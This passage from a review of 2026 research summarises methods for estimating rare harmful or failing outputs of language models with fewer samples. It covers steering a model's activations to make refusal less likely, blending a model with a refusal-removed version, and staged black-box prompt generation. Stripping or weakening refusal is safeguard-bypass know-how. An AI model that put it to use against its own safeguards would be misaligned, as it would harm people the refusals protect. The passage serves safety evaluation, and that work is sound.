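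For example, suppose one in 10,000 of the original model's replies is harmful, compared with half of the modified model's, and the modified model is 5,000 times as likely to give each harmful reply. In 1,000 replies from the modified model, about 500 are harmful. Each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, so together they count as about 0.1 failures. The estimated failure rate for the original model is therefore 0.1 in 1,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 replies from the original model would probably have contained no failures.

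Angell and colleagues create the modified model by adding a pattern to the original's internal activity that makes refusal less likely. Their method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It needs access to the model's internals. It can also underestimate the risk if the original model fails in ways that the modified one rarely does, because the sample may miss those failures.

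*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates rare failure rates by sampling questions instead of replies. Ordinary sampling would need about ten million questions to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a relative standard error of 10%. The researchers made about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers, and found that failures clustered around particular values. In one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. Their method learns which values cause failures and tests those more often. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer questions than ordinary sampling, but the reduction was usually less than 20-fold and sometimes close to nothing. The method works poorly when failures are spread evenly, and it can't target them until it has found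 some.

Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often a model complies with a harmful request by extrapolating from modified versions of it. They blend Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, with a version whose ability to refuse has been removed, and measure how often each blend complies. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the share of the original model rises. If blends with 70%, 80% and 90% of the original comply 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, the forecast for the original is 0.01%. The method needed up to 30 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to distinguish requests the model sometimes complies with from those it never complied with in 100,000 attempts. This tests how well the method ranks requests, so it doesn't show that the forecast rates are accurate.

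Making failures common can be dangerous, as Schwarzer and Niekum note. An offensive sentence does little harm, but a deliberately unsafe agent with real tools could do damage during the test. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, so testers don't have to build an unsafe one. The method periodically shifts effort towards unfinished replies that seem likely to end in the failure. It still produces more failures than ordinary sampling, so an agent would need a secure environment with either method.

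Outside evaluators usually can't modify a model or see its internal activity. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies. It divides a rare event into increasingly severe stages and multiplies the probabilities of moving from each stage to the next. If 10% of prompts produce a long reply, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, the last group is one prompt in 1,000. At each stage, the method generates new prompts similar to those that reached the previous one, instead of waiting for the rare event to happen by chance. With as few as 200 evaluations, it could estimate how often a model would produce excessively long replies. The researchers also tried it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the prompts are artificial strings of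 words, and the researchers say the results are meant for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.
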